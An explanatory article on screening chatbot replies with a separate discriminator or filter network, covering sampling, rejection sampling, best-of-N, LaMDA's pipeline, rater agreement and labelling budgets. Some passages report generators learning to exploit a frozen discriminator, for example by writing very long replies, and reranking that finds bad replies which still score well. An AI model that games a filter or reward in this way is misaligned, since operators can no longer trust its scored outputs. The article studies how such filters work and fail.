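# Filtering Language Model Replies with a Separate Discriminator Network

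## How a separate filter screens a language model's replies

Reply filtering controls what a chatbot tells its users without altering the language model that writes the replies. One network, the generator, drafts a reply to a conversation. A second network, called a discriminator or filter, estimates whether the draft fits the conversation. If the estimate is too low, the system withholds the draft and generates a new one, picks a different one, or sends a reply prepared in advance.

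A reply has to fit its context, which means the earlier turns of the conversation, the role the operator has given the assistant, and whatever the system knows about the user. Suppose a visitor tells a museum's assistant that she uses a wheelchair, asks about opening hours, and three turns later asks how to get to the Roman gallery. The generator drafts "Up the main staircase, then left." The draft is polite, grammatical and true, but she can't use the directions. A filter that read only the reply couldn't detect this problem.

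### How a language model samples a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the draw produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

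P(reply | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, survey ways to adjust the random draw of each token. The most familiar is temperature, a number by which the software divides the tokens' scores before turning them into probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, 0.5 sharpens the split to roughly 84 and 16, and 2 flattens it to about 60 and 40. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token. Another common adjustment, top-k sampling, discards all but the k most probable tokens before drawing.

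Two samples from the same context differ because tokens are drawn at random, and an early difference affects the rest of the reply because every later token depends on it. Replies often differ even at temperature 0, which should remove this randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed this in September 2025. The company sent a large open-weight model the same request, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the replies diverged further after that. They differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding then gives slightly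 different sums. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 replies were identical.

A question that gets a suitable reply in testing may get an unsuitable one a week later, even if nothing has changed, so testing each question once proves little. Sampling another reply is worthwhile only if the temperature is well above 0. In the Feynman test, any reply shorter than 103 tokens would have been repeated word for word.

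### What a classifier adds

A classifier is a network that assigns its input to one of a few categories, usually by estimating probabilities. People label a set of examples, and training adjusts the network's weights so that it gives those labels higher probability. For a reply filter, each example is a context plus one candidate, a drafted reply that no user has seen yet, and the label is "fits" or "does not fit". The network outputs a fit score from 0 to 1, which is the estimated probability that the candidate fits the context.

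To turn fit scores into decisions, the operator chooses a threshold, and the system rejects any candidate that scores below it. One practical advantage is that changing the threshold requires no retraining. A museum could use the same two networks for all its visitors but set a stricter threshold for school groups than for adults.

### From draft to reply

The generator drafts one or more candidate replies, and the filter scores each against the context. The system then rejects candidates, ranks them, or does both. If it rejects every candidate, it falls back on a stock reply ("Please ask at the information desk"), a weaker but more predictable model, or a human. Filtering also makes the user wait longer, because the filter cannot score a complete reply until the generator has finished writing it.

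Rejecting and ranking sound like variations on one idea, but they behave quite differently.

A gate looks at one candidate and passes it or stops it. If the system redraws after each rejection until something passes, it is doing a simple form of what statisticians call rejection sampling. Welleck and colleagues illustrate it with a program that needs output in JSON, a strict data format: sample from the model, throw away whatever is not valid JSON, repeat. The replies that emerge follow the distribution

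P(reply | context, passed) = P(reply | context) / Z for replies that pass, and 0 for the rest,

where Z is the share of the generator's drafts for that context that pass. So a gate leaves the surviving replies in the same proportions as before. If the generator was twice as likely to give one passing reply as another, it still is. The average number of drafts needed is 1/Z, which is barely more than one when nearly everything passes and twenty when only 5% does. For a context where nothing passes the loop never ends, so any real system needs a limit on redraws and a fallback behind it.

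Selection compares candidates with each other. In its standard form, best-of-N (also called reranking), the generator writes N candidates and the system returns the one with the highest score. It always returns a reply, which is convenient, but that reply will be unfit if all the candidates are. A larger N also shifts the output further towards whatever the filter scores highly. Welleck and colleagues warn that with many candidates, the search can find bad replies that score well, because a learned score only approximates what people want.

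The literature uses the term "filtering" loosely, sometimes for selection, which keeps a fixed number of candidates however poor the batch is. *Everyone is unique* (2026), a study of automated negotiation in debt collection, includes a step of this kind called "coarse-grained filtering". A language model compares N candidate replies in light of the dialogue so far and scores them for respect and empathy, transparency, and feasibility. It does this twice, the second time with the list reversed, because such judges tend to be influenced by the order of the candidates. The system then adds the two scores and keeps the top K replies.

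A filter that removes unacceptable replies combines easily with a ranker that chooses among the rest. *Generate, Filter, and Rank* (2019) tested this order on a system that wrote weather reports, using a small network to check grammar before the ranker. The filter had 98% precision, so nearly everything it let through was grammatical. Its recall was 72.8%, so it rejected more than a quarter of the grammatical candidates. That loss may hardly matter when there are many candidates for each report, but if there were only one, the same filter would send more than a quarter of grammatical replies to the fallback.

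### Discriminators trained alongside their generator

Many readers will know the word discriminator from generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, in which a discriminator learns to tell real examples from generated ones while a generator learns to fool it. Researchers still use this method in language modelling. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator whose reward is zero if its answer fails an automatic check and otherwise equals the discriminator's estimate of how likely it is that a human wrote the answer.

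That discriminator answers a different question from a reply filter's. For a given piece of text, the best possible adversarial discriminator outputs

D = h / (h + g),

where h is the probability that a human would write that text in that context and g the probability that the generator would. As the generator improves, g approaches h and D approaches one half for everything. Success makes the discriminator useless as a screen. A filter trained on fit has no such fate, because a wheelchair user's directions are wrong or right however human they sound. Damani and colleagues have a result that bears this out: when they trained a model to fix faulty programs using the discriminator's reward alone, it learned to make small, human-looking edits and got no better at fixing the programs.

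Joint training can, however, keep a generator from learning to exploit the discriminator. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a smaller model to imitate a larger one, with a discriminator that tried to tell their replies apart. When they trained the discriminator first and then froze it, the smaller model began exploiting the discriminator's weaknesses after about 300 training steps and wrote replies of up to 1,300 tokens. When the two trained together, the problem did not appear over thousands of steps. A reply filter also stays frozen while it is in service, but this does not cause the same problem because nobody is training the generator against it. If a team later uses the filter's scores as a training reward, the generator could learn to exploit the filter.

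Training the two networks separately is not enough to produce a filter that judges whether a reply fits the message. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, Kannan and Vinyals (2017) held fixed the generator behind Smart Reply, Google's feature for suggesting short email answers, and trained a discriminator on other emails. Half of the examples kept the human's reply, and the other half replaced it with a sample from the generator. The discriminator identified the source correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

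The discriminator learned something only partly useful. Its scores tracked length closely, and longer replies scored higher even when they were incoherent. Among replies of equal length, it ranked rarer wording higher, such as "Ya" above "Yes", and its ranking had almost no correlation with the generator's own (−0.02). These results don't count against Kannan and Vinyals's experiment, which sought a way to evaluate chatbots. But their labels recorded who wrote a reply rather than whether it fit the conversation. Apt machine replies were therefore labelled as negative examples, and the negatives included no human replies pasted into the wrong conversation. Training a filter for fit requires paying people to label replies for fit.

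### LaMDA

Google described LaMDA, a family of conversational models, in January 2022. The paper, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), remains the clearest published account of the whole pipeline, although the models are long out of date as chatbots and production systems now use newer filters. The researchers started with a model of 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) trained on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text. They then collected human judgements on its replies.

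To collect quality ratings, crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model, each 14 to 30 turns long. The total is 121,000 turns in the paper's text but 61,000 in its summary table. Other crowdworkers judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. A sensible reply made sense in context and contradicted nothing said earlier. A specific reply belonged to that conversation; "Me too" in answer to "I love Eurovision" is not specific, because it would fit almost any conversation. An interesting reply would catch someone's attention, or was witty or insightful. Five people rated every reply, and a label applied if at least three of them said yes. A reply that was not sensible automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting.

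The second label is there because a model can score well on sensibleness by giving evasive replies. Thoppilan and colleagues cite a deliberately dull program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". It scored 70% on sensibleness, higher than some large dialogue models.

The safety data came from 8,000 conversations with 48,000 turns. Crowdworkers chatted naturally, raised sensitive topics, or tried to provoke the model into breaking a written list of rules on harm, unfair bias and misinformation. Three people rated each reply, and it counted as safe only if at least two of them cleared it on every rule. Of 48,348 labelled replies, 41,810 were safe, which left about 13.5% as examples of what the filter should catch. Ordinary conversation would presumably have produced far fewer of these examples than provoking the model did.

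Thoppilan and colleagues wrote each label out as text: the context, a marker, the reply, the name of a quality such as "sensible" or "unsafe", and then a 1 or a 0. They fine-tuned the model to predict only the final rating token. To score a new candidate, the system appended the name of the quality and used the probability the model gave to the desired rating. The generator and the discriminator were the same network. Since that network had already processed the context and the reply while writing, scoring required processing only a few extra tokens. A separate filter has to read the whole conversation again, but its owner can retrain or replace it without changing the generator, and can use it to screen replies from a generator whose weights belong to someone else.

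At each turn LaMDA drafted several candidates. The system dropped any whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, then ranked the survivors by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and sent the top one. The weight of three was a setting that worked well in practice. It is not a veto. Suppose one candidate scores 0.95, 0.40 and 0.10 on the three qualities, for a total of 3.35, and another scores 0.80, 0.90 and 0.60, for 3.90. The second wins, with a one-in-five chance of making no sense. Only safety had a gate.

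Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) explain in *LaMDA*, Google's announcement of the work, that the team also used the same scores to filter the generator's training data, so that more of its drafts would be good to begin with. The team cut 2.5 million turns of dialogue to 800,000 and fine-tuned the generator on those.

The results for the largest model, as percentages of replies that human raters approved:

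| | Pre-trained model | With quality and safety tuning, filter and ranking | Full LaMDA, which also consults search tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Specific | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Safe | 88.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 |

Unsafe replies fell from 12% to 5.4%. Increasing size alone helped much less. Going from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised the untuned model's share of safe replies from 84.8% to 88%, while the 2-billion-parameter LaMDA, with all the treatments, reached 93.8%. The safety test used 1,458 turns held back from the provocative conversations, so these figures are for hard cases, and 5.4% can't be used to estimate the rate in everyday use.

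It is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the filter, because between the first column and the second, Thoppilan and colleagues switched on the safety filter, replaced the ranking rule and fine-tuned the generator on cleaner dialogue. The baseline already drew 16 candidates and returned the best by a formula based on probability and length. The table has no results for the fine-tuned generator with the filter off, so it cannot show whether filtering beats fine-tuning. Thoppilan and colleagues also did not publish the threshold or the share of safe replies that fell below it.

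LaMDA's labels also covered only part of what a museum would mean by context. Raters had to treat the conversation on their screen as everything the two speakers had ever said to each other, so they could not consider anything known about the user from elsewhere. Raters judged consistency with an assigned role separately, and the filter did not use those judgments. When the model played Mount Everest for educational purposes, raters found 91% of its messages consistent with the role, compared with 85% for the untuned model. Some of the inconsistent messages referred to the mountain in the third person.

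### Two kinds of error

Since LaMDA's error rates are unknown, invented ones will have to serve. Suppose that the invented museum's assistant drafts 100,000 replies a day, one per question, and that 2% of them are unfit. The filter catches 90% of the unfit replies and rejects 1% of the fitting ones. A day then looks like this:

| | Filter rejects | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfit replies | 1,800 caught | 200 missed | 2,000 |
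| Fitting replies | 980 wrongly rejected | 97,020 rightly passed | 98,000 |
| Total | 2,780 | 97,220 | 100,000 |

The 200 unfit replies that the filter lets through are false acceptances. The false-acceptance rate is their share of all unfit replies, here 10%. The 980 fitting replies that the filter stops are false rejections, and the false-rejection rate is their share of all fitting replies, here 1%. The flag rate is the share of all replies that the filter stops, rightly or wrongly, here 2.78%. People often confuse it with the false-rejection rate, perhaps because it is the only one of the three rates that an operator can read directly from the logs.

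The hypothetical filter cuts the share of unfit replies among those that visitors see from 2% to about 0.2%. Yet 35% of the replies it stops are fine, even though it rejects only 1% of fitting replies, because fitting replies outnumber unfit ones by 49 to 1. The share of mistaken rejections grows as the generator improves. If only 0.5% of drafts were unfit, the same filter would correctly reject 450 of every 100,000 drafts and wrongly reject 995, so more than two thirds of its rejections would be mistakes. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these effects, because the filter classifies about 98.8% of replies correctly and a filter that passed everything would still classify about 98% correctly.

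The museum would know only that the filter had stopped 2,780 replies and passed 97,220. To estimate the rest of this table, someone would have to read samples from both groups. Mistakes are quick to find among the stopped replies, since a hundred of them should include about 35 that were fit to send. Among the passed replies, a person would have to read nearly 500 to expect to find one that was unfit.

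## Defining a reply that fits its context

Anyone reading those samples has to know what makes a reply unfit. Narrow questions work better than "Is this appropriate?" because one reader will take that to be about tone and another about accuracy, and the museum can't tell from a "no" what to fix. Each of the six questions below comes with an invented reply from the museum's assistant that passes in one conversation and fails in another.

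| Question for the rater | Reply | Passes when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it make sense after the earlier turns? | "Yes, until five." | The visitor asked whether the café is open | The visitor asked which floor the café is on |
| Does it agree with everything said so far? | "The Roman gallery is open today." | Nobody has mentioned the gallery yet | The assistant said two turns ago that the gallery is closed for repairs |
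| Does it address this message in particular? | "There's plenty to see on all three floors." | The visitor asked whether the museum is worth a whole afternoon | The visitor asked where to find the Roman coins |
| Does it suit the assistant's role? | "I marched here from Gaul with my legion." | The assistant is playing a Roman soldier on a children's tour | The assistant is selling tickets |
| Does it suit the user's age and situation? | "The cut on the neck suggests an execution." | An archaeology student asked about a skeleton | A frightened six-year-old asked about the same skeleton |
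| Is it safe here? | "The lift by the shop is the quickest way out." | The visitor is leaving at closing time | The visitor says the fire alarm is ringing |

Every failure in the last column depends on something outside the reply, so the rater has to see the whole context. Contradiction and role are easy to confuse. Thoppilan and colleagues separated them by having the rater compare the reply with the conversation to find contradictions, and with a definition from outside the conversation to judge the role.

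Yes/no questions seem to suit judgments of whether a reply fits its context. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional scriptwriters to write dialogues, had language models draft the next turn at each point, and asked five people whether each draft was a reasonable continuation. In paid pilots, they also tried non-binary scales and asked which of two replies was more reasonable. Raters struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another because they tended to think a reply either made sense or didn't.

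It also helps to ask raters about something they can see in the text. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of AI agents for office work, had people check whether an agent's output used any item from a list of sensitive information. Each pair of raters agreed on 84% to 86% of cases. The right question may depend on the user. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, raters judge whether a reply would materially help when the user is an adult seeking to harm a child, and whether it is developmentally appropriate and safe for an adolescent when the user is a minor.

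### Why "makes sense" rewards dull replies

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which introduced Google's chatbot Meena, shows why keeping only the first question to save money goes wrong. It is the source of the "I don't know" program that LaMDA's developers cited, which scored 70% for sensibleness but 0% for specificity. Meena's developers averaged the two measures, which lowers the program's score to 35%.

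"I don't know" makes sense after almost any question, but each detail added to a reply is another chance to be wrong. Suppose the museum's generator gives directions with three details (the floor, the staircase and the side of the corridor) and gets each one right 95% of the time. All three are right only about 86% of the time, while "Please ask at the information desk" makes sense perhaps 99% of the time. A filter that learned only sensibleness, and couldn't check the details, would score the directions near 0.86 and the desk reply near 0.99. Best-of-N would pick the desk reply whenever the generator drafted it, and a threshold of 0.9 would reject the directions, so making the filter stricter would make the assistant's replies less informative.

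Adding a question about specificity screens out the worst replies, but some useless ones still pass. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of answering "How do I throw a ball?" with advice to pick it up and then throw it, which is sensible and specific but useless. Failing every "I don't know" is the opposite mistake. If a visitor asks what a sculptor was thinking and no record survives, "I don't know" is the right answer, so the museum's rules should allow it whenever the museum doesn't have the information.

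### How much context changes the label

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge the same harmful-looking request differently in different situations. The benchmark pairs each of 450 requests with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page. Context had a substantial and statistically significant effect on their judgments (p < 0.0001). But the contexts were opposites by design, so the experiment can't show how often context matters in ordinary conversation.

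Studies of online comments suggest that context matters in a minority of cases. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), one group of raters saw 250 Wikipedia discussion comments alone, and another group also saw the preceding comment and the discussion title. The label changed for 13 comments (5.2%), with some becoming toxic and others non-toxic. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) did the same for 10,000 posts and found that most toxicity scores didn't change. Those that did usually fell, meaning that raters found the post less toxic when they could see what it was answering. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), the same raters labeled posts again after three months, this time with the earlier tweets shown. Of the labels that changed, 81% went from toxic to non-toxic. Some of those changes were noise, since context did not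 seem particularly important in 31% of the cases examined.

Missing context biases relevance ratings in the opposite direction. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had crowdworkers rate the same film recommendations from 40 dialogues after seeing none, some or all of the earlier turns. Raters who saw less of the dialogue gave higher relevance ratings. A rater who doesn't know that the user asked for a comedy has no reason to mark down a horror film. Without context, raters seem to judge replies by their wording and tone, rating rude ones as toxic and helpful-sounding ones as helpful. Since a museum assistant's drafts are mostly polite, raters who label them without context would probably approve too many unfit ones.

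Siro and colleagues also found that showing raters only the user's first request gave ratings about as consistent as showing the whole dialogue. This worked because users in those dialogues tended to keep the same preference throughout. It would fail for a museum visitor who mentions her wheelchair in the fourth turn, because raters would not see that detail.

Whether a reply fits also depends on facts about the user. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from three language models to questions about health and money. A language model scored each answer for safety on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for people described in profiles that professionals had written. Answers that scored about 5 for the generic user scored about 3 for the most vulnerable. For example, advice to cut calories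 moderately before a big event may suit a healthy 27-year-old runner but endanger a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. Adding relevant facts to the user's question did not fully close the gap. The team had not formally validated the model's scores against human raters, so I would trust the direction of the gap more than its size.

Context does not always change how people judge a reply. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), people gave replies to toxic Reddit messages largely the same ratings whether or not they saw the name of the forum, the previous message and a summary of the user. A museum can check which of its questions depend on context by having people label a sample of replies with and without it. The sample can't be tiny, because at the 5.2% rate found for Wikipedia comments, only about 16 of 300 labels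 would change.

### Rules for what to allow

Even with full context, raters need to know what the museum counts as appropriate. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave their personal opinions, and any two of them agreed 74% of the time on average. A second group worked from a short definition of hate speech and agreed 73% of the time. The third had detailed guidelines and agreed 94% of the time. A one-line definition of "appropriate" will probably do just as little to improve agreement among the museum's raters.

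The guidelines should describe good replies as well as bad ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters that Anthropic built to block help with chemical weapons, among other things. Their written rules restrict replies about acquiring or purifying certain chemicals but permit explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications. The researchers consider the permitted categories essential for keeping the filters from blocking too much. The museum might pair "Don't give medical advice" with "Do say where the first-aid room is and which exhibits have flashing lights". Without the second rule, a cautious rater could fail a reply that a visitor with epilepsy needs.

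The rules will still not clearly cover some replies. Suppose a visitor asks for a translation of an obscene Roman graffito, and the raters disagree about whether the assistant should give one. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of such disagreements. Raters may have misread the task, which calls for better training and checks. The rule may be vague and need rewriting. Or the raters may hold different values, and the organisation has to decide how to accommodate them. A majority vote produces a label in all three cases but hides the cause. For the graffito, the museum could rule that adults may have the translation, add the example to the guidelines and relabel similar replies.

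Researchers have handled unresolved cases in different ways. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of when assistants should apply a user's stored preferences, kept only examples on which all three raters agreed. That makes the benchmark easier to interpret, but a deployed filter must also judge the hard cases, and a test without them will overstate how well it works. Thoppilan and colleagues let raters answer "maybe" and counted it against the reply for both quality and safety. This is sensible for safety, but for quality it trains the filter to reject replies that are only debatable. A museum would do better to store every vote, keep unresolved replies in the test set and report the results on them separately.

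### How far raters agree

Raw agreement can mislead when nearly every reply gets the same label. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

When the labels are yes/no and every reply has the same number of raters, D_o is the share of label pairs on the same reply that differ. D_e is the share that would differ if the pairs came at random from all the labels. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

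Suppose two raters label 100 museum replies. Each marks 10 as unfit, and they disagree on 10 replies, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is 0.10. Two labels drawn at random from all 200 would differ 18.1% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181, or about 0.45. If each rater had marked half the replies unfit, the same 90% agreement would give an alpha of about 0.80.

Many studies report kappa instead, a name for several measures that also correct for chance. The values below are therefore only roughly comparable.

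| What raters judged | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Is the post hateful, in your opinion? | kappa 0.20 | Röttger and colleagues |
| Is the reply specific? | alpha 0.30 | *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* |
| Quality of the next turn in a dialogue | kappa 0.33 | Subasic and colleagues |
| Is the reply sensible? | alpha 0.42 | *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* |
| Is the reply safe, given who is asking? | kappa 0.525 | *CAREBench* |
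| Did the output use sensitive information? | kappa 0.658 | *CI-Work* |
| Is the film relevant, given the whole dialogue? | kappa 0.70 | Siro and colleagues |
| Is the post hateful, under detailed guidelines? | kappa 0.78 | Röttger and colleagues |

Showing raters more context can raise or lower their agreement, depending on what they are rating. In Siro and colleagues' experiment, showing the whole dialogue instead of none of it raised kappa for relevance from 0.53 to 0.70 but lowered it for usefulness from 0.64 to 0.56.

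A filter gives one verdict per reply, so it cannot agree with every rater when raters disagree. If four out of five people say a reply fits, even the best filter agrees with a randomly chosen rater only 80% of the time. Subasic and colleagues' raters were unanimous on only about a quarter of cases. When the researchers tested a language model as a judge, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 93% as the raters' agreement increased. Such a judge's overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many disputed replies are in the test.

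Extra raters help when disagreements come from careless mistakes, but not when most raters share the same misreading. If each rater errs independently 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of five 0.9%.

Labeling errors distort test results most when unfit replies are rare. The invented museum's model writes 100,000 drafts a day, of which 2,000 are unfit. If raters label all of them, catch every unfit reply and wrongly fail 1% of the fitting ones, they will mark 2,980 replies as unfit, and 980 of those labels will be wrong. A perfect filter tested against these labels would appear to let through 33% of unfit replies. Before blaming the filter for a bad result, the museum should have a second group of people reread the replies on which the filter and the labels disagree.

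High agreement can also conceal a consistent bias. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Showing Haiku the preceding comment made the resulting distortion worse. The bias did not appear in chatbot dialogues, which is reassuring for labelling an assistant's replies, but the overall agreement score would not have shown whether it was present. Agreement needs checking separately for each kind of reply, such as those to children or those that give directions.

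### Who decides, and how many labels to keep

Detailed guidelines raise agreement by getting everyone to apply one view, which somebody has to choose. Röttger and colleagues warn that this choice can disregard minority beliefs if the people who hold them take no part in it. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that a person's demographic and psychological traits, as well as the content of the prompt, help predict how harmful that person will judge the prompt to be. A museum also cannot assume that people from one country will agree. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a study of child safety, three people from each country judged the same 50 pairs of replies under guidelines for their own culture, and agreement varied from country to country.

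When a language model does the labelling, the labels depend on which model is chosen. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of AI companions, found that switching to a different labelling model changed the labels three to five times more than quadrupling the number of turns the model could read.

The museum is responsible for what its assistant tells visitors, so its staff should make the final decision, but they shouldn't write the rules alone. A wheelchair user can judge directions better than a curator, and a teacher will know more about what upsets six-year-olds. One workable approach is to collect opinions from such people first, use their disagreements to write the guidelines, and then have raters apply the guidelines whether or not they agree with them.

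Asking raters for separate labels shows what is wrong with a reply, although a single verdict is cheaper and the filter eventually has to pass or reject the reply anyway. Thoppilan and colleagues found that looking at replies with low scores on a particular measure let them develop targeted fixes. A museum whose replies mostly fail for contradicting earlier turns has a different problem from one whose replies frighten children, and a single label would hide the difference. If a museum changes its policy, it can also combine separate labels under a new rule without paying anyone to reread the replies.

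Requiring a reply to pass all six questions would fail about 11% of good replies if raters wrongly answer "no" 2% of the time on each question and these mistakes are independent. The museum could instead reject replies only for contradictions, safety problems or unsuitability for the user, and let a low specificity score lower a reply's ranking.

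## Building a small training corpus

Once the museum has settled its questions and rules, it has to decide how many replies to pay people to label. A few hundred well-chosen examples can be enough to train a useful filter, though LaMDA's developers used tens of thousands. Showing that the filter works usually takes more labels than training it, and unfit examples cost the most for both.

### What 80 examples could do in 2023

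In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) trained safety classifiers on random samples of 10 to 2,000 examples, half from each class. They repeated the training three times at each sample size, with different random seeds, and averaged the scores. They used two Google models, PaLM 62B (62 billion parameters) and T5 XXL (11 billion).

The researchers put a soft prompt, a short run of artificial tokens that correspond to no words, in front of each text. Training adjusted only the numbers that represent these tokens and left the models' own weights unchanged. Ten such tokens gave PaLM 81,920 adjustable numbers. Fine-tuning all 62 billion of PaLM's weights on a small dataset risks overfitting, where the model memorises its examples and does badly on new ones.

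The table shows the results for offensive language. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are offensive with the share of offensive texts that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. For comparison, BERT, an older and much smaller network, was trained on 24,000 examples. PaLM was also tested with 6 or 12 examples in its prompt and no training on the task.

| F1 on offensive texts | BERT, 24,000 | PaLM, 6 or 12 in prompt | PaLM, 80 | PaLM, 2,000 | T5, 80 | T5, 2,000 |
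|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Sentences written to fool a classifier | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Conversations between people | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Conversations with a bot, last 2 turns (BAD-2) | – | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Conversations with a bot, last 4 turns (BAD-4) | – | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

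The second row is the well-known result, in which 80 examples beat 24,000. The last two rows matter more for a reply filter, and they are much less encouraging. About 36% of the turns in that test set are offensive, so a classifier that flagged every turn would score about 0.53. PaLM did no better than that with examples in its prompt. Training it on 80 examples raised the score, but not to the 0.81 that Xu, Ju and colleagues, who collected the data, reported in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021). Their network was one two-hundredth of PaLM's size, and they trained it on all 69,274 turns set aside for training, plus some older datasets. Judging a turn within a conversation seems to take many more examples than judging a sentence alone.

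Training on a small sample can fail outright. T5 XXL, trained on 80 examples, tended to give the more common answer every time. With 2,000, it caught up on single sentences but got slightly worse on conversations with bots. On news comments, even PaLM did worse with 80 training examples than with a dozen or fewer examples in the prompt, both at spotting dismissive comments and at applying the catch-all label "unhealthy".

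The researchers also used more labelled data than the 80 training examples. After each pass through the training data, they tested the classifier on 500 other labelled examples, and they kept the version that did best. A team copying the method would need 580 labels, or would have to choose between versions with much less evidence.

Mozes and colleagues also built a small dataset. An expert wrote 150 answers to questions on 75 controversial topics, and three experts labelled each answer for whether it covered several perspectives, stayed neutral and explained itself well. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. After training on 80 answers, PaLM scored 0.94, 0.96 and 0.88 on the three labels. The experts averaged 0.94, 0.95 and 0.90 against the majority vote, which included their own votes. But training on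 80 answers leaves at most 70 for testing, too few to separate scores this close. The researchers warn that a dataset written by one person may carry that person's biases, although a small one is easier to check.

### Competing with a model that needs no labels

In 2023 the baseline was a network trained on thousands of labelled examples. By 2026 it was often a general model given only a description of the categories. Labels are worth buying if training on them gives better results than that baseline.

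*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) measures how many labels a fine-tuned model needs, comparing it mainly with Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns a probability for each option the caller lists. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, overtook Jev on hate speech with 100 to 250 labels. It needed 2,500 to 5,000 on one dataset of user requests sorted by intent. On another, it never clearly overtook Jev, even with the full training set.

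A four-billion-parameter open model did better when the researchers trained a small set of added weights on top of it. It overtook Jev with at most 100 labels on two of the five tasks and at most 2,500 on all five. On the hardest task the lead was marginal, and it disappeared when the labels used to choose between versions were counted towards the budget. Iqbal and colleagues point out that small-sample results look better than they should when researchers use a large labelled set to choose between versions. The same problem affects the 2023 results, which relied on 500 extra examples.

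The number of examples per category also matters. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) fine-tuned a classifier on ten examples per category and compared it with GPT-4 working without examples. The classifier beat GPT-4 by more than 5% on two tasks, tied with it on intent and showed no benefit on sentiment. Tasks with many categories got more examples in total, which probably helped. At that rate, a filter with two categories would get only 20 examples.

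Labels may start to help soonest where the definition is local. People mean much the same thing when they ask to book a flight, but datasets define hate speech differently, and a general model can't infer which definition applies. A museum's rules are also local, which points towards needing hundreds of labels rather than thousands. However, none of these tasks tested whether a reply fits a conversation, and the results on bot conversations suggest that this is harder to judge. The museum should first try a general model with its written guidelines. If that works well enough, the museum can use its labels for testing.

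### Borrowed replies and real failures

If the invented museum's generator gets 98 drafts in 100 right, fitting examples are easy to collect, but unfit ones have to be found or made. The corpus should still include them. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) trained small language models to pick the right answer from a list. Models trained only on right answers often scored at least ten points lower than those that also saw wrong ones. On a test of choosing how a scene continues, one model scored 67% with right answers alone and 91% when it learned to score right and wrong endings against each other. Part of that gap may exist because the two versions scored endings differently. The wrong endings were also hard to rule out, because the dataset's makers had selected fluent ones that suited the surrounding words.

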